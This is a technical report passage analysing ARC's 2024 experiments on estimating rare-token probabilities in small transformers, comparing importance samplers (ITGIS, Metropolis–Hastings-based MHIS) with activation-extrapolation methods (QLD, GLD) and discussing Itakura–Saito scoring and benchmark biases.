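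That problem had five parameters to fit. A text proposal with 50,000 possible tokens at each of 25 positions has about 1.25 million, and de Boer and colleagues advise using more draws than there are parameters. ARC's budget of 65,536 inputs is far too small for that. Most tokens would never appear among the hits, so the fit would give them a probability of zero and exclude them from later draws, even if they appear in other inputs that belong to the event. Blending each new fit with the previous proposal, as de Boer and colleagues do in optimisation problems, prevents the zeros but adds no information about the unseen tokens. A gradient gives a score for every token at every position from every input, hit or not, which is a strong reason to use one here. It requires access to the model's internals, while the cross-entropy method needs only a score for each input. Wu and Hilton did not test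 the cross-entropy method.

### When two tokens must match

ITGIS scores a token only by its effect on the target logit, but the event depends on the target logit exceeding all the others. A token that raises every logit by 3 gets a score of 3 but doesn't make the event more likely. Scoring by the gap between the target logit and the largest other logit would correct this, but not the limits that come from treating positions separately.

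Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose that each of these positions holds one of V equally likely tokens, that the event occurs exactly when they match, and that a match raises the logit by a. Then μ = 1/V. A token v in one position raises the logit only if the other position also holds v, so its average slope is a times the probability of v in the other position. At the start, that is a/V for every token. Because the scores are equal, they cancel, and the proposal stays at p apart from sampling noise.

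The noise can make the estimate too low. If chance makes one token slightly more common at one position, its score rises at the other, which makes it more common there too. When a/T is greater than V, this feedback grows until nearly every draw is the same matching pair. With ten tokens, a = 10 and T = 0.5, the later batches consist almost entirely of hits, but they give an estimate of about 0.01 instead of the true 0.1 because the other nine matching pairs have dropped out of the sample.

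Better scores would not rescue the method. If the proposal draws the two positions independently, with probabilities q_1(v) and q_2(v), its relative variance per draw is

Σ 1/(V²·q_1(v)·q_2(v)) − 1, summed over all V tokens.

By Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, no proposal with independent positions can have a relative variance below V − 1 for this event, which is what naive sampling already achieves. The cross-entropy method also fails, because every token is equally common at each position among matching pairs, so the fit returns p.

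ITGIS also needs token positions to be independent in the input distribution itself. All eight of ARC's distributions meet this condition, but ordinary text does not, because each word depends on the ones before it.

A good proposal for the matching event draws one token at random and puts it in both positions. Every draw is then a hit with weight 1/V, which is exactly μ. A general method would have to find this dependence between positions from the model, which requires a score for the whole input.

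## How does a Metropolis–Hastings walk sample whole inputs?

MHIS, ARC's other importance sampler, scores the whole input by the target logit M_t(x) itself. Its proposal is the exponential tilt

q(x) = p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z.

This proposal can represent dependence between tokens, unlike one that samples each position independently. In the earlier example of two tokens that must match, where a match raises the logit by a, all matching pairs are equally likely under q, and each is exp(a/T) times as likely as any mismatched pair. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a = 10 and T = 1.45, about half of draws from q match, compared with one in a thousand under p.

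A program cannot draw from this q directly, because Z is a sum over every possible input. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of ARC's models and 25 free positions, there are about 10¹¹⁷ possible inputs. But Z cancels in the ratio q(x′)/q(x), so comparing two inputs takes only one model run for each. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm uses these ratios to sample from q.

### A walk with the right frequencies

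The algorithm produces a chain of inputs, each made by changing the one before. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, compares it to a museum visitor using a small torch to look at a painting during a blackout. The beam lights only part of the painting at a time, but the visitor can move it until they have seen every part.

From the current input x, the program draws a candidate x′ from a move distribution φ(x′|x). (Statisticians usually call φ the proposal distribution, a name that importance sampling already uses for q.) It then computes the acceptance ratio

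r = q(x′)·φ(x|x′) / [q(x)·φ(x′|x)].

If r is 1 or more, the walk moves to x′. Otherwise it moves with probability r, and if it stays, x counts again as the next input in the chain.

This rule works because, if many walkers are spread over the inputs in proportion to q, it keeps them distributed that way. When r is below 1 for a move from x to x′, the fraction of all walkers that makes this move in one step is q(x)·φ(x′|x)·r, which equals q(x′)·φ(x|x′). The ratio for the return move is 1/r, which is above 1, so walkers at x′ always accept it, and the fraction that moves back is also q(x′)·φ(x|x′). The two flows cancel for every pair of inputs, a property known as detailed balance, so the walkers remain distributed according to q.

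A single walk is enough if it can eventually get from any input to any other. As Robert explains, averages along the walk then converge to averages under q, wherever the walk began. MHIS meets this condition because its moves give a positive probability to every token that p allows.

The algorithm came from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 1953. Its first version used symmetric moves, for which φ cancels from the ratio. *Computing Bayes* (2022) recounts that Hastings extended the rule to asymmetric moves in 1970 and stressed that the target need be known only up to a constant. MHIS relies on both points because its moves are asymmetric, favouring tokens with high slopes, and its constant Z is unknown.

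### One step of MHIS

Wu describes each step of the walk as follows:

1. Pick one of the input's positions at random. Call it i, and call the token there u.
2. Take the gradient of the target logit at the current input x, which gives a slope g(v) for every token v at position i.
3. Draw a replacement v with probability proportional to p_i(v)·exp(g(v)/T).
4. Run the model forwards and backwards on the new input x′, and compute r.
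5. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more.

MHIS uses gradients at the current input, whereas ITGIS averages them over many inputs. If the last token is "cat" and the logit is high only when the last two tokens match, the gradient at the second-to-last position favours "cat". The idea of gradient-guided token swaps comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding jailbreaks. That method searches for the best prompt, while MHIS has to visit inputs in proportion to their probability under q.

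For a single-token swap, the acceptance ratio becomes

r = [p_i(v)/p_i(u)] · exp((M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T) · φ(x|x′)/φ(x′|x).

Suppose the chosen position holds token A, the alternatives are B and C, and p gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Let T = 1, and let the slopes relative to A be 1 for B and 3 for C. The products p·exp(g/T) are then 0.980, 0.027 and 0.201, so the program draws C with probability 0.201/1.208, or about 17%.

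Suppose the program draws C, and the target logit rises by only 1.5 instead of the predicted 3. At the new input, the slopes relative to A are 1 for B and 2 for C, so the probability of drawing A from there is 0.980/1.081, or about 91%. The first two factors of r multiply to (0.01/0.98)·exp(1.5), or 0.046. The last factor is the probability of drawing A from C divided by that of drawing C from A, which is 0.907/0.166, or 5.45. Multiplying 0.046 by 5.45 gives r ≈ 0.25. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and replaces A with C if the number is below r. Otherwise, A stays.

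The low ratio corrects for the gradient's error. If the slopes had predicted every swap at this position exactly, r would have been 1. The program could also have drawn the replacement from p alone. It would then have proposed C on 1% of visits and always accepted it, whereas with the gradient the walk switches from A to C on about 4% of visits (17% × 25%). More accurate slopes make the walk move faster, but its long-run frequencies are correct even when the slopes are poor.

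The same T appears in q and in the move distribution φ, but it doesn't have to, because the acceptance ratio corrects for any φ that can reach every input. Positions in the input distribution p don't need to be independent either, because r depends on p only through the ratio of its values at two inputs. A walk can also run over a model's answers, as Dorman and colleagues' does.

### Turning the walk into an estimate

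The importance weight of an input is p(x)/q(x) = Z·exp(−M_t(x)/T), which still contains the unknown Z. Averaging exp(−M_t/T) under q cancels the tilt:

E_q[exp(−M_t(x)/T)] = Σ p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T)·exp(−M_t(x)/T)/Z = 1/Z.

MHIS therefore estimates Z from the inputs that it has already recorded, as n divided by the sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all n of them. Substituting this into the importance-sampling average gives

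estimate of μ = (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all recorded inputs).

The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's paper, repeated in Wu's thesis, gives the weight as exp(M_t/T)/Z. This is q/p, the inverse of the correct weight, and would count an input more heavily the more the proposal favoured it. Both texts define the estimate with p/q, so the line looks like a misprint and is not evidence that the experiments used the wrong weight.

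An estimator of this form is called self-normalised importance sampling, which Owen and Zhou (2020) describe as a common alternative to ordinary importance sampling. Rebeschini notes in lecture slides that, with independent draws, it converges to the right answer as the sample grows. It also converges when the draws come from a walk, because its numerator and denominator are both averages along the walk.

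The estimate is biased at any finite sample size, however. With a single draw, the ratio is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so its average is the hit rate under q, regardless of μ. Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased even with one draw.

Self-normalising also limits how small the error can be. When μ is small, the estimate is roughly the total weight of the hits divided by the total weight of the misses, so both must be sampled well. A proposal that always hits, which is ideal for ordinary importance sampling, would always give an estimate of 1. Owen shows that the best self-normalised proposal is proportional to p(x)·|1(x) − μ|, which hits exactly half the time. Its large-sample relative variance is 4(1 − μ)²/n, or about 4/n for a rare event.

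At that floor, a relative standard error of 10% takes only 400 independent draws, compared with a billion for naive sampling at μ = 10⁻⁷. The matching event with 1,000 tokens reaches the floor at T = 1.45, because all the hits share one weight and all the misses share another. For that event, any proposal that samples positions independently has a relative variance of at least 999 per draw.

### The inputs that the walk seldom visits

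Most events are harder to cover with one temperature. Estimating the numerator requires inputs in the event, while the sample for the denominator should represent all inputs that p produces, most of which have a low target logit. The walk seldom visits these low-logit inputs, and each one it does visit has a large weight. If an input's logit is 10 below another's and T = 1, its weight is about 22,000 times as large.

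The earlier ten-position example, in which the event requires at least eight right tokens, shows the effect. The figures below are for independent draws from q, so they exclude any error from the walk.

| Temperature T | Relative variance per draw, Z known | Relative variance per draw, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 2,700,000 | 2,700,000 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 39,000,000 |

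The best temperature for ordinary importance sampling works very badly for the self-normalised version. At T = 0.25, a typical draw has eight or nine right tokens. Inputs with two or fewer right tokens make up 93% of the probability under p, but about 70% of runs with 65,536 draws contain none of them. In those runs the denominator is typically about 0.07 of its correct size, so the estimate is about 14 times too high. At T = 0.1, every draw is a hit in nearly every run, so the estimate is exactly 1.

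A temperature near 0.5 works best here because the typical draw has four or five right tokens, about halfway between an ordinary input and the event. A sample of 65,536 then contains nearly 2,000 hits and enough ordinary inputs to estimate Z to within about 3%. Running the model on 65,536 draws from p and averaging exp(M_t/T) would also estimate Z, but with an error of about 29%, because that average depends on high-scoring inputs that p seldom produces. It would also require extra model runs, so ARC reused the walk's samples.

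Wu reports that how Z was estimated made little difference in practice, and that most of the error came from other steps. In the example at T = 0.5, estimating Z accounts for more than half of the variance but adds only about 3% error, so errors from the walk could easily be larger. Wu and Hilton also chose temperatures by the accuracy of the final estimates, which would have led them to avoid values that make the denominator very inaccurate. Their scoring fitted a correction curve to each method's outputs, so it could have hidden an error in Z that was similar for every token.

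The temperatures chosen for MHIS ranged from 0.67 to 3.34. They were higher than those for ITGIS in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, as expected if self-normalising calls for a weaker tilt. But the two methods use different scores, and a higher temperature also helps the walk move around, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Like ITGIS, MHIS favors inputs with a high target logit, even when another token's logit is higher. A walk can therefore spend many steps on inputs where the target token comes a close second. These misses add nothing to the numerator, and they add little to the denominator because their weights are as small as those of hits with the same target logit.

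### Burn-in and correlated steps

Wu and Hilton ran 32 independent walks for each target token. Each walk began at a random input from p. They discarded its first 1,024 steps and recorded the next 2,048. This gave 65,536 recorded inputs, the same number as for ITGIS, but took 98,304 steps in all, so MHIS used about 50% more model runs than ITGIS.

The discarded steps are called burn-in. A walk that starts at an ordinary input takes time to reach the high-logit inputs that q favours, and until then it visits low-logit inputs far too often. Because those inputs have large weights, even a few from the start of each walk could dominate the denominator and push the estimate towards zero. Robert notes that one can determine when a chain has converged in very few settings, so the length of the burn-in is a judgement.

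After burn-in, each input still differs from the one before by at most one token, so 65,536 recorded inputs contain much less information than 65,536 independent draws. Robert measures the loss by dividing the number of steps by

κ = 1 + 2·(sum of the correlations between values 1, 2, 3, … steps apart).

The result is also called an effective sample size, but it measures repetition along the walk, while the earlier formula measures unevenness in the weights. A self-normalised walk can have both problems.

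Suppose an input has 30 free positions, and every step replaces the token at one of them with a fresh draw. Any quantity that depends on a single position then has a correlation of 29/30 from one step to the next, which makes κ = 59. The 65,536 recorded inputs are then equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones. If the same factor applied to the whole estimate, the floor of 4/n would correspond to a standard error of about 6%. Rejected moves and fixed positions make the loss larger. One of ARC's input distributions is a template in which only 10 of the 29 positions vary, so about two-thirds of the steps in the pseudocode pick a position that cannot change.

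### Walks that stay in one place

A walk mixes slowly when its position still depends on where it started after many steps. In the matching example, the walk changes one token at a time, so it must pass through a mismatch to get from one matching pair to another. At T = 1.45 this is no obstacle, because half of the steps that pick one of the two positions end in a mismatch. At T = 0.5, only about one such step in 486,000 does. Each walk then stays at the first matching pair it finds, and the run usually records no misses, so it returns an estimate of 1 when the true probability is 0.001.

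A walk can have a high acceptance rate and still explore poorly. In this example the slopes predict every swap exactly, so the walk accepts every move, but nearly every move redraws the token already there. Robert demonstrates a similar failure on a one-dimensional target with several separate peaks. With moves of up to 1 in either direction, the walk accepted about half of its candidates and reproduced the target well in 10,000 steps. With moves of up to 0.1, it accepted more than nine in ten but explored only one of the peaks.

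The event may also contain separate clusters of inputs, such as two unrelated kinds of prompt that both produce the target token. A walk that finds one kind may have to cross a wide stretch of low-logit inputs to reach the other. Owen's slides show a cross-entropy sampler with this problem. It was estimating the probability that at least one of two Gaussian variables exceeds 6, but it moved towards only one of the two regions where this happens and underestimated the probability by about half.

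Running 32 walks from different starting points makes MHIS less likely to miss a cluster. If each walk stays in the first cluster it finds, and has a 10% chance of ending in a particular cluster, all 32 will miss that cluster in about 3% of runs. If the chance is 2%, they will all miss it in 52% of runs. This chance depends on the slopes around ordinary inputs, which may have little to do with the cluster's share of the event's probability, so almost no walks may reach a cluster that accounts for half of μ. Comparing the walks with each other will reveal some failures to mix, but not a cluster that all of them have missed.

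Raising the temperature makes it easier for a walk to return to ordinary inputs and then move to a different cluster. It also produces more of the low-logit inputs needed to estimate the denominator, but fewer hits. Missing clusters makes the MHIS estimate too low and missing low-logit inputs makes it too high, so a plausible value may be the result of two large errors that offset each other.

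## What did ARC's 2024 experiments measure and find?

Measuring such errors requires events with known probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used language models small enough to run billions of times. They gave ITGIS, MHIS and two activation-extrapolation methods roughly 65,000 model runs per target token, then compared the estimates with reference values from brute-force sampling.

### Models, inputs and target tokens

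The three models were transformers, the standard kind of language model, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each layer is one round of processing, and Wu notes that modern models can have over a hundred. The models came from TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models. They were trained on web text and Python code.

Each model received random strings from eight input distributions:

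| Name | Tokens per input | Random inputs | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters | Development |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, at their frequency in Python code | Development |
| colon | 34 | Tokens at their frequency in Python code, always ending with a colon | Development |
| if | 34 | Tokens at their frequency in Python code, always starting with "if" | Development |
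| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation | Held out |
| english | 26 | Words and punctuation at their frequency in English text | Held out |
| spanish | 25 | Letters and spaces at their frequency in Spanish text | Held out |
| icl | 29 | A template of the form "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and "for" | Held out |

Because the positions are independent, most of these inputs are nonsense. One english string starts "ating. is invent School not found from". The name icl stands for in-context learning, because the earlier pairs in the template give the model enough information to infer that the next word should start with the last letter.

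Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and tested on the other four only after the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both halves. This split guards against designs that happen to suit a few distributions, but it doesn't apply to the importance samplers' temperatures, which Wu and Hilton tuned separately for every distribution.

To get the reference values, ARC ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token had the highest logit. For each combination of model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For two of the models, the hex distribution had only 159 and 135 such tokens. The 24 combinations gave about 5,900 targets in total.

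The reference values also have sampling errors. As Parulekar and Liu point out, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² draws, which gives its reference value a relative standard error of about 48%. At 10⁻⁵, the expected count is about 43,000 and the error is 0.5%.

Selecting targets by measured probability adds a small bias for the rarest tokens. Four hits correspond to a measured probability just below 10⁻⁹, so a token needs at least five to qualify. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting five or more, and if it does, its reference value is more than twice its true probability.

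### An equal budget with unequal costs

Wu and Hilton wanted a sample budget too small for naive sampling but large enough, in theory, for Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), their main activation-extrapolation method. QLD turns n samples into n² artificial ones, so 2¹⁶ samples yield 2³², about four of which should produce a token with probability 10⁻⁹.

The methods had roughly equal numbers of model runs, but some needed more compute per run. ITGIS and MHIS need a forward and a backward pass for each input, while QLD and the simpler Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) need only forward passes. MHIS also had burn-in steps in addition to the runs allotted to every method.

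The difference is larger when someone wants estimates for many tokens. QLD's and GLD's samples don't depend on the target token, so the same 65,536 runs work for all 256 targets. The importance samplers start a new search for each target, which takes about 17 million runs for one combination of model and distribution. The benchmark's comparison is therefore fair for a user who cares about one output, but it understates the compute advantage of QLD and GLD for a survey of many outputs.

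### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

At the last position of the input, the model's final activation is a vector of 512 numbers. The model computes every logit from this vector with one matrix multiplication, so requiring the target token's logit to exceed token i's logit is a linear inequality in the activation. The target token has the highest logit when all 48,261 of these inequalities hold. Together they define a convex region of activation space, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

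QLD estimates how often activations land in this region without needing any input that puts them there. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Whiten the activations. This means subtracting their average and applying a linear transformation that gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between perpendicular directions.
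3. Choose a direction d, and split each whitened activation into its component along d, called y here, and the remainder z.
4. Pair every y with every z, and return the fraction of the n² pairs for which the target token has the highest logit.

Suppose the model outputs the target token only when y and z are both in the top 1 in 10,000 of their values. If y and z are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 samples, about 6.6 have a high enough y and about 6.6 have a high enough z, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every y with every z gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 produce the target token, a fraction of 10⁻⁸.

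These pairs contain less information than 4.3 billion separate draws, because they reuse the same 65,536 values of each part. In the example, QLD's relative standard error is about 57%. The error would be 15% with 4.3 billion separate draws and about 3,900% with naive sampling using 65,536 draws.

QLD depends on y and z being independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose z tends to be extreme whenever y is extreme in either direction. The correlation can still be zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, but high values of y and z would occur together far more often than once in 100 million draws, so QLD's estimate would be much too low. If high values of y and z never occurred together, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still return 10⁻⁸.

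The choice of d also matters. If the event depended on y alone, none of the 65,536 samples would contain a suitable value and the estimate would be zero, so the event should depend about equally on y and z. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened activation for which the model outputs the target token. If whitened activations were Gaussian, this activation would be the most likely of those that produce the target. Finding it requires only the model's output weights and the mean and covariance of ordinary activations.

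Parulekar and Liu later found a bug in the public code for this step. The code wrongly marked some activations near the boundary of the winning region as outside it. Correcting the bug improved QLD's results, so the method works better than the 2024 losses indicate.

For any fixed z, changing y moves the activation along a straight line. The winning region is convex, so the values of y that put the activation inside it form a single interval. The program solves the inequalities for the two ends of the interval and uses a sorted list of the y values to count how many fall between them. This avoids testing all 4.3 billion pairs, and the running time grows only slightly faster than n.

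Wu describes some alternatives that performed worse. One replaced the samples of either y or z with a Gaussian, which gives a positive estimate even when no pair lands in the winning region. Another tracked means and covariances through the network layer by layer instead of sampling the final activations. The second method failed because the real activations were far from Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible inputs.

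### Gaussian Logit Difference

GLD is a simple baseline. On each random input, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any token. This gap is zero when the target token has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD computes the gap's mean and standard deviation, treats the gap as Gaussian, and estimates the probability that it reaches zero. This probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ if the mean is five standard deviations below zero and 10⁻⁹ if it is six below.

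A Gaussian can't describe this gap exactly, because the gap is never above zero. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced the tail probability with a more flexible formula,

exp(−(a·m/(s + ε))² + b) + c,

and fitted its four constants to the reference probabilities for each distribution. So GLD in practice summarises each target token by roughly one number, the ratio m/s, and uses a fitted curve to turn this into a probability.

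The Alignment Research Center also scored a constant guess, which gives every target token in a distribution the same estimate. It treats the best constant's score as the performance of naive sampling, since naive sampling would return zero for nearly every token. This slightly understates naive sampling. If the targets' probabilities were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, about 16 of the 256 targets would appear at least once in 65,536 draws, mostly those near the top of the range, so naive sampling would do a little better than a constant.

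### Itakura–Saito loss

To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss. Write p for the reference probability and q for the estimate. (In earlier sections these letters stood for the input distribution and the proposal.) The loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of p to q, so an estimate of 10⁻⁸ for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ gets the same loss as an estimate of 10⁻⁴ for a true probability of 10⁻⁵. With squared error, the rare tokens would contribute almost nothing to the loss.

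| Size of error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 94 | 3.6 |
| Estimate of zero | Infinite | – |

The loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates by the same factor. A safety team might well want this, since an underestimate can hide a real danger, but a few severe underestimates can dominate an average. ARC's post prints the formula with the two probabilities swapped, which would penalize overestimates more instead. This report uses the version in the paper and in Wu's thesis.

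Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. The expected loss of reporting q is E[p]/q + ln q plus terms that don't depend on q, and this is smallest when q equals E[p], about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

By the same calculation, the best constant guess for a set of tokens is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. For probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and guessing it every time gives an average loss of 2.4.

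### The correction for zero estimates

ITGIS and MHIS sometimes found no input that produced the target token, and returned zero. A single zero would have made the average loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through the correction

a·x^c + b

before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid rewarding a correction that merely memorised the targets, they fitted it to all the tokens but one, scored the token they had left out, and repeated this for every token. (GLD's formula already contains fitted constants, so they scored it directly.)

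The factor a removes an error that is the same for every token. The exponent c stretches or compresses the estimates on a logarithmic scale, so a value below 1 pulls extreme estimates together. The constant b, which is added, hardly changes the larger estimates but replaces every zero with the same small positive number.

If a method's estimates were all exactly a hundred times too low, setting a = 100 would correct them and the method's loss would be zero. The reported losses therefore measure how well a method's estimates track the true probabilities from token to token, after those probabilities have been used to correct the overall scale. One of Parulekar and Liu's objections to the benchmark is that the losses do not show how close a raw estimate would be to the truth for a user who has no true probabilities to fit to.

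The correction also limits how badly a method can score. If its outputs are uninformative, the best fit is a constant, so the method should score roughly no worse than a constant guess, however wrong its raw estimates were.

### Average results

These are the average losses of the five approaches on the 4-layer model, over all eight input distributions:

| Method | Average loss, 4-layer model | Reduction compared with a constant guess |
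|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.62 | – |
| GLD | 2.48 | 5% |
| QLD | 2.16 | 18% |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 27% |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 44% |

Both importance samplers did better than QLD, and GLD was barely better than guessing a constant. Even MHIS removed less than half of the constant guess's loss. Its average loss of 1.48 equals the loss from a single estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Little of this loss comes from noise in the reference values, since a method that returned the exact probability would still have an average loss of about 0.1 on tokens near 10⁻⁹ and almost none on tokens near 10⁻⁵.

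On the 1-layer model, ITGIS did better than MHIS, scoring 1.37 against 1.55. MHIS scored about the same on the smallest and largest models, while ITGIS was clearly worse on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to stronger interactions between tokens in bigger models. The experiments covered only three model sizes, all tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

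Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log-probability, which treats overestimates and underestimates equally. This is not a proper scoring rule, but the results were qualitatively the same and are easier to interpret. Exponentiating the root mean squared error gives a typical factor by which an estimate misses. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the factor on the 4-layer model is about 5 for MHIS, 7.5 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for a constant guess.

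Suppose a failure has a true probability of 10⁻⁷ and a service handles a billion queries a day, so it has about 100 failures daily. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 5 would predict either 20 or 500 failures a day, and one that is wrong by a factor of 14 would predict about 7 or 1,400. Either estimate is accurate enough to tell whether such failures will happen every day or once a decade. The factor of 14 looks good only because the benchmark's targets all lie within four orders of magnitude and the person choosing the constant already knew that range.

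The improvement looks larger when measured by how much of the variation between tokens each method explains. On a logarithmic scale, MHIS leaves about 37% of the constant guess's squared error, ITGIS about 58% and QLD about 69%.

### Differences between input distributions

Losses varied widely around the averages. MHIS succeeded most clearly on icl, the template of letters and words, where its loss on the 4-layer model was 0.55. A single estimate that is 2.4 times too low or 3.6 times too high would have the same loss. QLD's loss on the same targets was 2.39, not much better than the average for a constant guess.

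Averaged over the three model sizes, MHIS did better than ITGIS on hex but much worse on spanish. The importance sampler with the better overall average could therefore be the wrong choice for a particular kind of input. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the 1-layer model on spanish.

This was an awkward outcome for ARC, which was more interested in activation extrapolation. A commenter in the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, who refers to ARC's research programme as "our agenda", called the paper a negative result for the programme, though not a conclusive one, because the method the programme inspired did worse than the baseline. Wu is also cautious about QLD's win over the constant guess and GLD, calling those baselines "quite weak" and saying the result should not be seen as particularly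 impressive.

### Prediction error is not variance

Researchers usually report the benefit of importance sampling as a variance-reduction factor, the variance of naive sampling divided by the variance of the new estimator with the same number of draws. Wu and Hilton instead report how well a method's estimates predict the reference values after the fitted correction. This measure cannot be converted into a variance-reduction factor, or the reverse.

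A loss of 1.48 could come from an estimator that gives nearly the same answer on every run for a given token, but is too low for some tokens and too high for others. It could also come from one that is right on average for every token but varies widely from run to run. More samples would steadily improve the second estimator but might do little for the first. The fitted correction makes the loss even harder to interpret, because it removes any error shared by all tokens and compresses the estimates when they are noisy.

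Parulekar and Liu ran QLD repeatedly on the same tokens and found that its estimates varied little from run to run compared with how much its errors differed between tokens. So rerunning QLD and averaging the results would not remove most of its error on this benchmark. They report repeated runs for QLD and their own method, but not for ITGIS or MHIS, whose variance is needed to calculate a variance-reduction factor.

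ARC has published its code, so somebody could measure this directly by running ITGIS and MHIS many times on the same target tokens and recording the raw estimates. For a token with probability 10⁻⁷, naive sampling with 65,536 draws has a relative variance of about 150. An importance sampler with a relative variance of 1.5 would be as precise as naive sampling with a hundred times as many draws. Squared distance from the reference value would be a safer measure than spread around the estimates' own average, because repeated runs can give similar estimates while all missing the same part of the event.

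## Why did importance sampling beat the activation-based methods, and does the ranking hold?

In ARC's experiments, ITGIS and MHIS predicted the reference probabilities better than QLD, but the reasons are less certain. Wu and Hilton ran one test that bears directly on the cause, giving QLD extra samples. The other explanations come from reasoning about how the methods work.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Parulekar and Liu ran the same methods on the same benchmark but didn't fit the estimates to known answers before scoring them. QLD then beat both importance samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution.

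### Triggers that a search could find

An importance sampler gives a positive estimate only if it draws an input that triggers the target token. Wu and Hilton note that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as searching for bad inputs in adversarial training. QLD can give a positive estimate without drawing a triggering input. The samplers should therefore do well only when triggers are easy to find.

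The benchmark probably favoured the samplers by making triggers easier to find. A token could be a target only if it had appeared at least five times in the 4.3 billion reference draws, so every target had known triggers. The models were small, and the target logit gave the search a direction to follow on every input. ARC did not set out to include outputs whose triggers no practical search can find.

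Even so, the samplers often found no input that produced the target token, so they returned zero. They could still score well, because ARC's fitted correction replaced every zero with a small positive number. With that correction, a zero is still useful because it suggests that the token is one of the rarer ones.

Suppose a method estimates the probability exactly for every token whose probability is above 10⁻⁷ and returns zero for the rest. If the targets are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, half of its estimates are zero. After the correction, its average Itakura–Saito loss would be about 0.4, well below the 1.48 that MHIS scored on the 4-layer model. So a sampler could top ARC's ranking by finding triggers for only the more common half of the targets.

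It is plausible that the samplers won because triggers were findable, but nobody has tested this directly. ARC did not vary the difficulty of the search while keeping everything else the same.

### How much QLD gains from pairing

QLD splits each activation into a component y along one direction and a remainder z, then pairs every y with every z. The pairing helps only if the target token depends on both parts. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three cases in which y and z are independent standard Gaussians.

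If the token appears when y exceeds 10, z is irrelevant, so pairing doesn't help. QLD then needs about μ⁻¹ samples to reliably get a positive estimate, the same as naive sampling. If the token appears when y + z exceeds 10√2, the two parts contribute equally, and QLD needs only about μ^(−1/2) samples. If it appears when y + 2z exceeds 10√5, z contributes twice as much as y, and QLD needs about μ^(−5/9) samples.

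These exponents follow from how far a Gaussian sample reaches. The largest of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n). Suppose the condition is αy + βz > c, with α² + β² = 1. Naive sampling needs one draw in which the whole sum exceeds c, so √(2 ln n) must reach c. QLD can pair the largest y with the largest z, so it needs only (α + β)·√(2 ln n) to reach c. Since μ is roughly exp(−c²/2), this gives

n ≈ μ^(−1/(α + β)²).

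The table applies this formula to a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and ARC's budget of 65,536 samples. The last row adds a case where the chosen direction matters no more than an average direction among the 512.

| Contribution of y and z | Samples needed | Samples at μ = 10⁻⁹ | Rarest token within reach of 65,536 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| y alone | μ⁻¹ | 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| z twice as important as y | μ^(−5/9) | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
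| Equal | μ^(−1/2) | 32,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| y is one average direction of 512 | μ^(−0.92) | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

A two-to-one imbalance does little harm, since QLD can still reach nearly the whole range of targets. An average direction would be almost useless because z contains the other 511 directions, so ARC's choice of direction matters a lot. ARC's three cases show what would happen if that direction carried too little of the effect, but not how much it carried in the experiments.

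### The plateau

An unequal split makes QLD noisy. Drawing more samples reduces that noise, but not the error from a false assumption of independence. Wu and Hilton therefore ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples to separate the two problems. Its performance improved at first, then levelled off while still worse than that of the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main limit.

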